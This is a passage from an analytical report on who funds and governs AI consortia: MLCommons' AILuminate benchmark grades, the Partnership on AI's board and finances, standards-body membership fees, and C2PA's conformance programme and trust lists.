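Much of the change since AILuminate's launch has been the addition of languages and models. MLCommons added French at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). That May, it published grades for more models, showed a trial version in Chinese and announced work on Hindi with the Indian trade association NASSCOM (MLCommons, 2025). By May 2026, it had benchmarked 109 models, according to its page *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

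A second benchmark measures how much a model's safety declines under jailbreaking, when users try to trick it into breaking its rules. A company with a good ordinary grade might look worst on this benchmark. In June 2026 it was still a draft, and MLCommons was focusing on models with downloadable weights. It was leaving the models' names out of the report, as it does for all benchmarks in development. Anonymity is reasonable while the method is unsettled, but until it ends the results cannot embarrass any particular company.

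In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers would be able to run the benchmarks before releasing a model, and the results would be turned into a risk label for people who buy AI systems or manage their risks. Google and Microsoft both sell systems that the label could cover. If buyers start to require it, the two companies will have helped create a condition of entry to their own market.

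### Could the benchmark embarrass its funders?

OpenAI is on MLCommons' list of organisations whose people have worked in the group, but taking part did not guarantee it the highest grade awarded when the benchmark launched. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that GPT-4o, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, received Good, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the list with Very Good. Two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, also received Very Good.

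However, GPT-4o's grade was only a mild embarrassment, because MLCommons describes that grade as competitive and no model reached Excellent. A grade of Fair or Poor for the main product of a company that funds the benchmark would be stronger evidence of independence.

Some of the most detailed criticism of the benchmark came from people who built it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of version 0.5, whose developers had listed problems that could give users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on those problems for version 1.0, and the list grew to include failures for which nobody had found or adopted a remedy. This openness is hard to reconcile with a simple account of capture, although a published list of weaknesses harms vendors less than a low grade would.

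A critic could add that the vendors helped choose the models, can practise for the test and are graded on a scale based largely on what other models already achieve. MLCommons replies that its directors must act in the organisation's interests and that it develops the tests openly. It also says several outside suppliers write the prompts and vendors have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons selected Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group that worked in Hindi, as one of the prompt writers.

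A single company such as Google would struggle to rig its own grade, because the prompts are secret, the evaluator is private, and its competitors in the working group would have every reason to object. Rivalry offers much less protection against choices that suit all the vendors, such as setting a lenient threshold for "Good" or keeping jailbreak results anonymous for a long time. Charities and public bodies are more likely to oppose those choices. They can do so in the open working group, but they cannot vote for the board.

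The board matters because the working group does not make every decision. Ghosh and colleagues report that the group settled design questions by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. If choosing which companies to test and name counts as a business decision, the people making it answer to a board that companies and academics elect. The jailbreak benchmark should be a clearer test of their independence once it is no longer a draft, because the policy on unfinished benchmarks will no longer be a reason to withhold the companies' names.

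## Who decides at the Partnership on AI

Unlike at MLCommons, half the directors of the Partnership on AI must come from non-profits and half from companies, under bylaws described on the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* page. Companies give most of their money without tying it to a project, and directors have no say over what a project concludes. These rules address the most obvious worry about the Partnership, that the technology companies that founded it and still help to fund it will control it. But the Partnership's guidance is voluntary, so its independence matters only if the guidance changes what companies do.

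### Equal seats

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership in September 2016. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that each company would have one of the board's ten seats and that academics and non-profits would have the rest. After Apple joined in 2017, each side had six seats, with Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind sharing one.

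The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page lists 18 directors. The table updates that list with the replacements the Partnership announced in August 2025 and the officers it appointed in 2026.

| Company directors | Non-profit and public-sector directors |
|---|---|
| Amazon | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
| Apple (term ended in 2026) | AI Collaborative |
| Capital One (vice-chair) | BBC (chair) |
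| Google DeepMind | Brookings Institution (vice-chair) |
| IBM | Brown University |
| Intel | Ford Foundation |
| Meta | University of Pretoria |
| Microsoft | Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation |
| OpenAI | The Why Not Lab |

Two of the company seats are uncertain. The Partnership on AI did not name a successor when it announced that the Apple director's term had ended. Its annual report for 2025 does not list IBM's new director among those who joined that year, although the August announcement included her.

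The bylaws sort directors by their employer's legal form, which can change. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the first six non-profit directors. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) described OpenAI as a non-profit research company. For the non-profit and company sides to balance today, OpenAI's director has to count as a company representative. Legal form is also a rough guide to interests. The BBC counts as a non-profit, but it makes and distributes media and helps approve C2PA's specifications, so rules on synthetic content would affect it much as they would a platform.

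An older list of directors on the Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team* page has seven company employees, five people from outside non-profits and the Partnership's own chief executive. Companies and non-profits are equally represented only if Google and DeepMind count as one and the chief executive counts as a non-profit director.

*Transparency and Governance* does not give the majority the board needs for a decision. If it is a simple majority of the 18 directors, a proposal needs ten votes. Either the nine company directors or the nine non-profit directors could then block a proposal by voting together, but neither group could pass one alone.

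### What the directors decide

The Partnership's board approves the overall research and strategy but makes no decisions about "the substance or outcomes" of individual projects. The stated reason is to stop directors from dictating results when research goes against the founding companies' profits. At C2PA, by contrast, the steering committee approves the text of each specification.

This protects a report once the work is under way, but the board still makes several decisions before that point. Directors can shape which subjects the staff take up. They also approve the chief executive's pay and every application to become a partner, the Partnership's term for a member organisation. A company that disliked a project would therefore do better to object when the board discusses strategy than to wait for a draft.

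A company employee has chaired the Partnership for most of its history. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the founding chair, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him in October 2023 (Partnership on AI, 2023). The BBC's Jatin Aythora took over in 2026.

### How much money comes from companies

Companies make an annual charitable contribution once the board has admitted them. Non-profit partners pay no dues, according to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), a study of how organisations from different sectors make rules for synthetic media. Claire Leibowicz wrote it at the Oxford Internet Institute, but she is also the Partnership's head of AI and media integrity, according to its staff list.

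The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports 2024 revenue of $9.0 million, of which $8.4 million came from contributions and most of the rest from rent. The return does not separate money given by companies from money given by foundations. The only figures for that split come from the Partnership's own report on 2025, which attributes 53% of revenue to companies and 47% to philanthropy. If the shares were the same in 2024, companies gave about $4.8 million.

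The return does show how much the Partnership depends on large donors. To keep its status as a public charity, it must show that at least one-third of its support comes from a broad base. The test covers five years and excludes whatever any one donor gave above 2% of total support, here roughly $700,000. Donors gave $33.3 million between 2020 and 2024, and $15.0 million of it, about 45%, was above that limit. The remaining $18.4 million was 52% of total support. The donors' names are not public in the return, and some of them may be foundations.

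Because company gifts are for general operations, a company cannot defund a single report it dislikes. It can still give less the next year, and the Partnership is more exposed to that than it used to be. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a summary of its tax filings, shows a deficit in every year from 2019 to 2023. Net assets at the end of 2018 equalled more than four years of spending at that year's rate. By the end of 2024, after spending had nearly tripled, they equalled about ten months of spending.

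### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership's 2023 framework on synthetic media is its closest counterpart to C2PA's work. It addresses those who build the tools, create content with them or distribute the results. For a synthetic video of a politician, these might be a software company, a campaign team and a social platform. Leibowicz describes the framework as a voluntary policy on transparency, consent, and responsible and harmful uses. In this example, the campaign would have to consider whether the politician had agreed to appear, and all three would have to consider how to tell viewers that the video is synthetic. The framework suggests ways to do this, including watermarks and signed metadata of the kind C2PA specifies.

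Leibowicz worked on the framework herself. She lists the outside institutions that took part in it or in an earlier project, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook ran for detection software and the Partnership helped to govern:

- **Companies:** Adobe, Bumble, D-ID, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia and TikTok
- **Media organisations:** the BBC, CBC and the New York Times
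- **Civil society:** Code for Africa, First Draft, Meedan, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Thorn and WITNESS

Companies make up slightly more than half of the names on the list, so the equal split on the board does not extend to projects. The list does not show who argued for which clause. Seven of the listed institutions also sit on C2PA's steering committee, while the Partnership itself is only a C2PA contributor.

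Organisations that support the framework submit case studies on how they have applied it. Eighteen had done so by the time the Partnership published its analysis, and the last round came from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa. The case studies make some of these organisations' practices public under their own names. But each supporter describes its own conduct, so a platform that labels synthetic videos badly has no reason to report its failures. The framework has no outside tester like the laboratory in the invented rule on preserving manifests.

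Leibowicz also describes no penalty for a supporter that ignores the guidance. The board could presumably end a partnership, but this would not threaten the many supporters that are not listed as partners. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* does not list Bumble, D-ID, Respeecher, Synthesia or TikTok among its partners.

### What participants told Leibowicz

Leibowicz interviewed 23 people for about an hour each. Thirteen came from institutions that had worked on the framework or the detection challenge: seven from companies, three from media organisations and three from civil society. The other ten were policymakers in North America and Europe, whom she included partly because they might be more critical of the Partnership.

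The participants' praise is weaker evidence than their complaints, because the sample favours people who thought the work worth doing and because they were talking to someone who had worked on the projects they were judging. Several of the people she approached declined because of constraints from their employers.

A civil society participant had mixed views on the Partnership's independence, saying that it was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy" but that there was "just enough distance", and that it would lose its purpose if it did too much of industry's bidding. That is probably about as much independence as equal seats and unearmarked gifts can provide.

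Participants had more doubts about the remedies. One company representative was "coming to terms with how limited labeling and disclosure is". Many interviewees disliked labels that show only whether AI was involved, because a colour correction and a fabricated speech could get the same label. They wanted viewers to learn what had changed and how much it mattered. A media participant said it was hard to agree on a standard label because platforms and broadcasters guard "every square inch" of the screen.

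The harshest comments were about voluntary rules in general. A company representative who had worked on such commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though useful for learning what motivates the companies that sign. Another thought they were an important first step towards agreement that legislators could later use. These views are compatible if a government eventually legislates.

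### Access Now leaves

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It had joined with reservations, writing in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards alongside them.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". It had hoped to affect corporate behaviour, but wrote that the Partnership had not "changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and accepted that the Partnership's output could not be made to match that position.

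More non-profit members would not have solved this problem. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020), more than half of the members were already non-profits, civic bodies or human rights groups. The ACLU, which campaigned for bans on facial recognition, had a director on the board, as did Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership produced an educational resource on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

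Terah Lyons, then the executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge as a sign of progress, and said work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the issue internally. She declined to name the organisations involved, so outsiders could not check the claim about fairness. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect and would not always be "in the best position to take a stance".

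The detection challenge is a modest example because companies were asked to support research, not to give up a product. A media participant later told Leibowicz the lesson was that deploying deepfake detectors would be "unethical". The Partnership had taken a firmer line in opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. But VentureBeat does not identify any founding company as a seller of those tools, so this position is weaker evidence that the Partnership could contradict its funders.

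### Does voluntary guidance hold off regulation?

When the Partnership launched, Parloff wrote that it appeared to aim, at least in part, at "dispelling and defusing public concerns" about AI. He did not accuse the founders of trying to forestall regulation, but a calmer public would put less pressure on legislators. A policymaker quoted by Leibowicz came closer to that charge when discussing the voluntary guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, saying that companies love it because they can claim to comply and "there's no enforcement".

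The Partnership's later work does not fit a simple version of this theory. At its launch, it said it did not intend to lobby governments. It now lists its work on the EU AI Act's code of practice among its achievements for 2025, and its *Global Government Engagement Lead* advertisement describes a post that includes answering governments' calls for evidence. Answering these calls is not necessarily lobbying, and it could lead to stricter or weaker law. The most useful evidence would be whether the Partnership asks in its submissions for duties that its corporate funders have opposed.

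Since Access Now left, the Partnership has made several changes that could affect its independence. In 2025 it set up the SAIGE Council, a standing group of outside researchers and experts who advise on the independence and rigour of its work. It also created a European steering committee and admitted 13 new partners. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a philanthropic fund. The supporters of its synthetic media framework are publicly named, whereas in 2020 VentureBeat found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members contributed to its policy papers.

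However, some of the most adversarial civil society groups are no longer partners. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none of them is on the 2025 list of partners. Access Now is also absent, and the list does not include reasons for any of the absences. The ACLU, Article 19 and WITNESS are still listed.

None of these changes makes the guidance binding, although equal seats can stop companies from dictating what it recommends. Suppose the staff proposed that every supporter of the synthetic media framework must let an outside laboratory test its labels and publish the results. The directors would have no say over the findings, but they would probably have to approve a programme on that scale as a matter of strategy. Under a simple majority rule, the nine company directors could block it. If one of them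 sided with the non-profits and the programme passed, any supporter that disliked the tests could withdraw from the framework and go on distributing synthetic media as before.

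## What a membership fee buys

A company that dislikes the Partnership's guidance can walk away from it with few consequences. A small charity has trouble getting enough standing in a standards body to matter. At list prices, Google's places at C2PA, MLCommons and the Coalition for Secure AI cost a total of $195,000 a year, which is trivial for Google but more than a charity with 15 staff could pay. The charity can buy a vote in some bodies for $10,000 or less, but others would not sell it one however much it offered.

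### Price against power

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts open-source projects for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The Coalition for Secure AI, which OASIS (2024) launched as one of its projects, writes guidance and tools for securing AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which six large AI developers work on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Among the older bodies, W3C sets standards for the web, the Unicode Consortium gives each written character a code that all computers share, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's basic protocols.

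Most of these organizations publish their membership fees, including the Agentic AI Foundation (*Members*), the Coalition for Secure AI (*Join Us*), the W3C (fee calculator) and the Unicode Consortium (*Membership Levels*). The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives conditions for joining but no fee. The IETF has no membership fee because it has no formal membership, as Standards Law's *Governance, Process, and Getting Things Done* explains.

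| Body and level | Annual fee | Price date | Extra conditions | Working-group vote | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA, steering | $35,000 | 2026 | Invitation; Linux Foundation membership | Yes | Yes |
| C2PA, general | $5,000 | 2026 | Committee approval; Linux Foundation membership | Yes | No |
| C2PA, contributor | None | 2026 | Committee approval | No | No |
| MLCommons, company with 500 or more staff | $90,000 | October 2025 | $90,000 joining fee | Yes | By election |
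| MLCommons, company with 10–499 staff | $18,000 | October 2025 | $18,000 joining fee | Yes | By election |
| MLCommons, non-profit with 10–499 staff | $18,000 | October 2025 | $18,000 joining fee | No | No |
| Agentic AI Foundation, platinum | $350,000 | 2026 | Linux Foundation membership; eight places, all taken | Yes | Yes |
| Agentic AI Foundation, gold | $200,000 | 2026 | Linux Foundation membership | None listed | Shared, by election |
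| Agentic AI Foundation, silver | $5,000–$75,000 | 2026 | Linux Foundation membership | None listed | No |
| Agentic AI Foundation, associate | None | 2026 | Approved non-profits, universities and public bodies only | No | No |
| Coalition for Secure AI, premier | $70,000 | Undated | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Coalition for Secure AI, general | $1,300–$31,500 | Undated | None listed | Yes | Apparently |
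| Frontier Model Forum | Not published | 2025 | Must build or deploy frontier models | Not stated | Yes |
| W3C | $953–$77,000 | July 2024 | None listed | Yes | By election |
| Unicode Consortium, full | $50,000 | Undated | None listed | One vote | By election |
| Unicode Consortium, supporting | $20,000 | Undated | None listed | Half a vote | No |
| Unicode Consortium, associate | $5,000 | Undated | None listed | No | No |
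| IETF | None | No fee to date | None | Nobody votes | Not for sale |

In version 5.0.1 of the Joint Development Foundation agreement, C2PA's steering fee was $27,000 and general membership already cost $5,000. Under that version, the steering committee also had to approve every new member, including non-paying contributors. MLCommons' prices are probably out of date, because its list carried a notice that dues would rise from 1 June 2025.

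C2PA's paying members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which adds a second fee. The Agentic AI Foundation charges organisations less if they already belong to the Linux Foundation, and the difference suggests that such membership costs $5,000 a year for an organisation with fewer than 100 staff and $20,000 for one with 5,000 or more. LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation project, gives existing Linux Foundation members a discount in the same range.

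A group of members can pay more in total than another and still get less power. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members, including Huawei, JPMorgan Chase and Red Hat. At list price, they pay a combined $3.6 million a year, while the eight platinum members pay $2.8 million. Each platinum member has a guaranteed board seat, but a gold member can only nominate a candidate for a shared seat. By then the foundation had 146 members in all, according to TelcoNews' *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (2026), and the new chair was an executive at Amazon's cloud business.

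The Coalition for Secure AI is much cheaper to join. It lists a seat on its governing board, with one vote per organisation, as a benefit of membership, not just of premier sponsorship. If this holds in practice, a company with nine staff pays $2,600 for the same vote that costs Google $70,000.

Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to Siviq, which reproduces part of the Forum's tax return. The six directors in the 2025 report came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. If the six companies had supplied all of it in equal shares, each would have paid $500,000.

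An organization can also withdraw rights that a fee once bought. The Linux Foundation's bylaws used to let individual affiliates appoint directors. Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* reported that the foundation had removed the clause without announcing it. Individuals could still pay to be "supporters", but they had no vote.

### What a vote would cost a small charity

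Suppose a human rights group in the United States has 15 staff and wants to keep provenance records from exposing people who film abuses. It doesn't yet belong to the Linux Foundation. To use a vote, it needs an engineer who can read a draft specification, join the calls and write alternative text. Assume an engineer costs $150,000 a year in pay, taxes and benefits. If the group can spare half of an engineer's time, that comes to $75,000 a year.

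| Body | Cheapest route to a vote | Fees in the first year | Fees plus half an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | No votes, but anyone can take part | None | $75,000 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | General sponsor | $6,300 | $81,300 |
| W3C | Non-profit member | $7,900 | $82,900 |
| C2PA | General member | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| Unicode Consortium | Supporting member, half a vote | $20,000 | $95,000 |
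| Unicode Consortium | Full member, one vote | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Gold member, sharing a seat | $220,000 | $295,000 |
| MLCommons | None; $36,000 buys observer status | – | – |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | – | – |

Some of these prices could be lower. Unicode offers non-profits a discount on request. The Coalition for Secure AI has a $1,300 rate for some non-profits, though the wording seems aimed at trade associations and academic bodies. C2PA's agreement doesn't specify a tier of Linux Foundation membership, so a charity might find a cheaper one than the $5,000 assumed here. W3C would charge the same group $1,905 if the group were based in India, and it charges $2,250 to new American members with ten or fewer staff and revenue below $3 million.

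Staff time is the main barrier to taking part in C2PA's working groups, W3C and the Coalition for Secure AI. Fees are at most about 12% of the total cost. Even if half of an engineer's time cost only $40,000, C2PA's fees would be a fifth of the total. A 15-person group would also be giving up one-thirtieth of its workforce, the equivalent of 500 people at a company with 15,000 staff.

The fee itself is the obstacle at the Agentic AI Foundation, where a gold membership costs almost as much as employing one and a half engineers. The group could join free as an associate or pay $10,000 as a silver member, but neither level includes a vote on the board. The fee is also a serious obstacle at Unicode, where a full vote costs as much as a third of an engineer.

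Elsewhere, money alone would not get the group a place. A C2PA steering seat would cost it about $40,000, including Linux Foundation dues. A foundation grant could cover that, but the committee has to invite the group. The platinum places at the Agentic AI Foundation are full. According to its membership page, the Frontier Model Forum admits only firms with the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and they must promise at least three years of financial support. At MLCommons, the barrier is the group's legal form, and its best option is to send its engineer to the open working group on Croissant, which is free.

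### Do companies' time and connections change the result?

The best evidence on commercial interests comes from the IETF, where entry is free. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. He measured the share of email addresses on each group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before a draft arrived, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

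Companies might be drawn to harder technical problems that take longer anyway, so a simple comparison of commercial and academic groups would be misleading. Simcoe instead compared the standards that IETF working groups publish, which specify exactly what developers should build, with the groups' informational and experimental papers, which carry no endorsement. Both go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies have much less reason to fight over a paper that nobody has to follow. If commercial participation slows standards more than it slows the other papers, the difference is probably due to conflict over who gains.

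Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of roughly eight months for a typical standard. The average standard in the sample took 774 days.

Simcoe offers a bargaining model to explain this. Each member of a committee backs a different design, and the member with the best one can offer the others concessions in return for their agreement. Some delay is useful, because the designs improve while people argue. But suppose a concession costing the winner $10 is worth only $6 to the member that receives it, because it makes the design clumsier. The winner then won't offer enough to satisfy everyone, and the losers keep holding out for their own designs even after further delay has stopped being worthwhile. In the model, this excess delay happens only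 if winning brings private gains *and* concessions are inefficient.

This is reasonable evidence of a cause, but it assumes that companies don't fight over the unendorsed papers. Authors might also move a controversial standard to the unendorsed track to escape opposition. To guard against this, Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft as a sign of its authors' original intent. The study measures how long agreement took, not whose design won or whether the public was worse off.

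Simcoe also found that drafts from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, and suggested that these authors were less able or willing to make concessions. A company can trade a patent licence or a change in its product for support, while a charity has little to offer except its approval. If the human rights group faced the same delay, the extra months of its half-time engineer's work would cost between $18,750 and $37,500, more than its C2PA fees.

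Membership seems to give a company useful contacts as well as a vote. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) studied 3GPP, which writes mobile-phone standards, and the private consortia its members also belonged to. Companies that took part in consortia went on to contribute more to new 3GPP specifications. Those connected to other members through consortia also found it easier to change specifications already under way.

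Leiponen examined whether joining more consortia leads companies to write more proposals, or whether ambitious companies just do more of both. She followed the same companies over time and used two outside events, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms, which changed companies' connections for reasons other than their own plans for a particular specification. This makes a causal effect plausible. She advised policymakers to keep consortia open and ensure that fees don't shut out small companies.

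*Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) found a similar pattern in patents, using the membership of 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005. Companies connected through technical consortia were more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to a mobile standard. On its own, this is weaker evidence of influence, because companies working on similar technology have reasons both to join the same consortium and to cite each other.

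These studies suggest that free contributor access to C2PA may be worth more than the lack of a vote implies, if contributors can attend the working groups where people form alliances. They also suggest that a member that pays $5,000 and never sends anyone gets very little for its money. But the mobile-phone companies were negotiating over patents worth large sums, and C2PA members have less of that motive because its licensing is royalty-free.

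### Choosing a friendly body

A company that can afford several memberships can also choose where to take its proposal. Lerner and Tirole modelled this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, a technology's sponsor picks a certifier, knowing that some are more sympathetic to sponsors and others care more about users. The certifier examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it.

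A sponsor wants the most lenient standards body that users will still believe. If its technology is obviously good, it can choose a lenient body because users need little persuading. But a lenient body's approval won't convince users to trust doubtful technology, so the sponsor has to go to a tougher body and make more concessions, such as cheaper licences. As a result, lenient bodies may endorse better technology on average.

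*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) compared the procedures of standards bodies with these predictions. More sponsor-friendly bodies demanded fewer concessions from sponsors and tended to have higher-quality standards. These are correlations, and a sponsor-friendly body may attract well-funded companies that would have produced good technology anywhere.

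Both results make capture harder to identify. A consortium with lenient rules may produce good standards and still let its sponsors avoid concessions that a stricter body would have demanded. AI companies also have several consortia to choose from. Google and Microsoft helped found both the Coalition for Secure AI and the Frontier Model Forum, and both sit on C2PA's steering committee. A proposal on labelling synthetic content could plausibly start in several of these groups, and a small charity could afford to take part in only one or two.

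### Open entry, unequal participation

If fees concentrated power, participation should be more equal in a standard that anyone can help write for free. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on two standards for how AI agents find and work with one another. ERC-8004 comes from the community around the Ethereum blockchain, which has no membership requirement and settles most questions by rough consensus. Google started A2A and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Anyone can contribute to A2A, but eight corporate representatives on a steering committee make the binding decisions.

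Wang and Zhang collected 4,323 public comments and proposals, used a language model to label them, and linked people who had posted in the same discussion. They then calculated a Gini coefficient for the number of links each person had. It is 0 if everyone has the same number and approaches 1 if a few people have nearly all of them. It was 0.804 for ERC-8004, the open standard, and 0.779 for A2A, the corporate one. The three best-connected people accounted for 32% of the links in ERC-8004 and 15% in A2A, where two worked for Google and one for Microsoft.

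The comparison describes two cases and can't show what caused the inequality. The data included only 142 records from ERC-8004 and left out A2A's steering committee meetings and Google's internal reviews. Trust and security took up 35% of the ERC-8004 records but 4% of A2A's, a difference Wang and Zhang attribute to how each community is governed. A simpler explanation is that ERC-8004 is a standard for establishing trust between strangers, so its contributors talked about trust.

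The measure is also a poor indicator of power. The A2A committee can still overrule an active contributor, while ERC-8004's authors deployed their software before the standard was final. A later review, *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), concludes that open entry does not ensure inclusion. That conclusion is well supported, though the data cannot show that the two forms of governance are equally concentrated.

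The IETF charged no membership fee, but the private sector's share of its participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001, according to Simcoe. Companies had more reason to take part as the internet became commercial, and they could pay people to do it.

### The case for charging

The usual defence of fees is that somebody has to pay for the work. The Coalition for Secure AI says its dues cover technical administration, management of intellectual property, collaboration tools, outreach and events. MLCommons has to maintain secret test prompts and run models against them. The Unicode Consortium depends entirely on dues and donations, according to its *Appendix B*, so it could not abolish its fees without finding other funding.

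C2PA's costs are harder to judge from outside, but its income from dues can be estimated. At current prices, 11 steering members and 37 general members pay $570,000 a year. Under version 5.0.1 of the agreement, the Linux Foundation takes 9% of the first $1 million for finance and administration, or about $51,000. The Joint Development Foundation lets projects set up and operate under its legal structure for free if they supply their own websites and other services. C2PA's fees therefore pay for services it has chosen to have, which may well be worth the money.

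Some other bodies cover these costs without charging everyone who wants a say. The Partnership on AI lets non-profits join for free, but as a result it relies heavily on large donors. W3C charges its largest American members almost ten times what it charges a non-profit. The Coalition for Secure AI lets any developer take part in the technical work without paying, though only members can approve specifications or decide when to send them to ISO.

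The defence that consortia need the money is weakest for MLCommons' paying observers. They pay the same dues as companies of their size, so that need cannot explain why they have no vote. It also doesn't explain why the Agentic AI Foundation limits platinum members to eight, when a ninth would bring in another $350,000. A small board may be easier to run, but that is a separate reason from needing money.

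C2PA could waive general membership dues for ten non-profits at a cost of $50,000 a year, about 9% of its estimated dues income. For most of them, though, dues are a smaller expense than the staff time needed to take part. Funding a half-time engineer at one charity would cost $75,000 on the assumption used here, or about $6,800 from each steering member. The engineer could then attend the meetings where members write the drafts, but the post would depend on money from companies whose proposals the charity might need to oppose.

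## Who controls certification and trust lists

A charity that pays C2PA's fee and sends an engineer to every meeting can vote on what a manifest may contain, but it has much less say over whose manifests are trusted. Anyone can implement the specification without joining, according to C2PA's *FAQs*, but only products that pass the conformance programme can get a signing certificate from an issuer on the trust list. Certified checking tools must consult that list, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page explains.

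Suppose the human rights group builds its own phone app for filming abuses and follows the specification exactly. Until C2PA certifies the app, checking tools will treat its signature as coming from an unknown source. A newspaper that accepts only trusted credentials would reject the videos, regardless of how the members had voted on the specification. Certification can also weaken a strict specification if C2PA approves products without examining them.

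### From an unofficial list to a formal programme

C2PA (2025) described its first trust list as "internally maintained & unofficial". The list determined which signers appeared as valid on the consortium's Verify website. Dom Guinard, a product director at the certificate issuer SSL.com and co-chair of a C2PA working group, said in Digimarc's 2026 webinar *Beyond the spec* that the list had been "fairly easy to get on". Critics had complained that a signer could pretend to be a tool it was not.

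The consortium also had little control over companies that used its specification. In a May 2025 talk, Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped to design the conformance programme, said that once a specification is out, "you can't control the use of the specification" (summarised in Trust over IP, *The C2PA Conformance Program*, 2025). C2PA launched the programme the following month.

On 1 January 2026 C2PA froze the old list. C2PA says companies can keep using certificates from the old system until they expire, but checking tools no longer have to accept them. A company that wants every certified tool to trust its new files must therefore apply to the programme, even if it had no vote on the change.

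### How a product gets certified

The steering committee governs the programme, and a Conformance Task Force administers it. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page describes Sony as co-chair of the steering committee as of December 2026, so a camera maker helps lead the body that governs camera certification.

The table combines the process described in *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) with the accounts in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* and SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*.

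| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | The company fills in a form | Open to members and non-members |
| Legal agreement | The company accepts C2PA's requirements and a procedure for disputes | C2PA |
| Evidence | The company describes its product, how it makes and stores keys, and how it prevents misuse | C2PA sets the requirements |
| Assessment | Programme staff review the application and ask questions | Conformance Task Force |
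| Listing | C2PA publishes the product and its highest permitted assurance level | C2PA |
| Certificate | An issuer checks the company and the product | Any issuer on the trust list |
| Display | A tool reads a signed file and reports a result | The tool's maker, within C2PA's rules |

The assurance level indicates how confident a reader can be that a product signs only what it should. Level 1 has more flexible requirements. Level 2 requires the product to keep its signing key in protected hardware and to supply fresh evidence of its security when it requests a certificate. The issuer writes the level into the certificate, so a newspaper or a court could accept only Level 2 certificates.

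A certificate may cost a small applicant nothing. SSL.com's free tier includes one Level 1 certificate, valid for a year, and 10,000 trusted timestamps, enough for about 27 videos a day if each needs its own timestamp. With only one certificate, the human rights group would have to either copy the same key to every phone, which is dangerous, or sign everything through its own server, which would then hold a record of activity that a hostile government might want.

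At launch, the programme relied on self-assertion, meaning companies themselves declared that they met the requirements. Perry said this was because "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Outside auditors were to come later. Perry and Scouten's slides from November 2025 list independent attestation and an increase from two assurance levels to four for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark.

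That date appears to have slipped. In August 2026 the Content Authenticity Initiative still described two levels and an application based on diagrams and documents. In the Digimarc webinar, Guinard described audits like those for web certificates only as a possibility.

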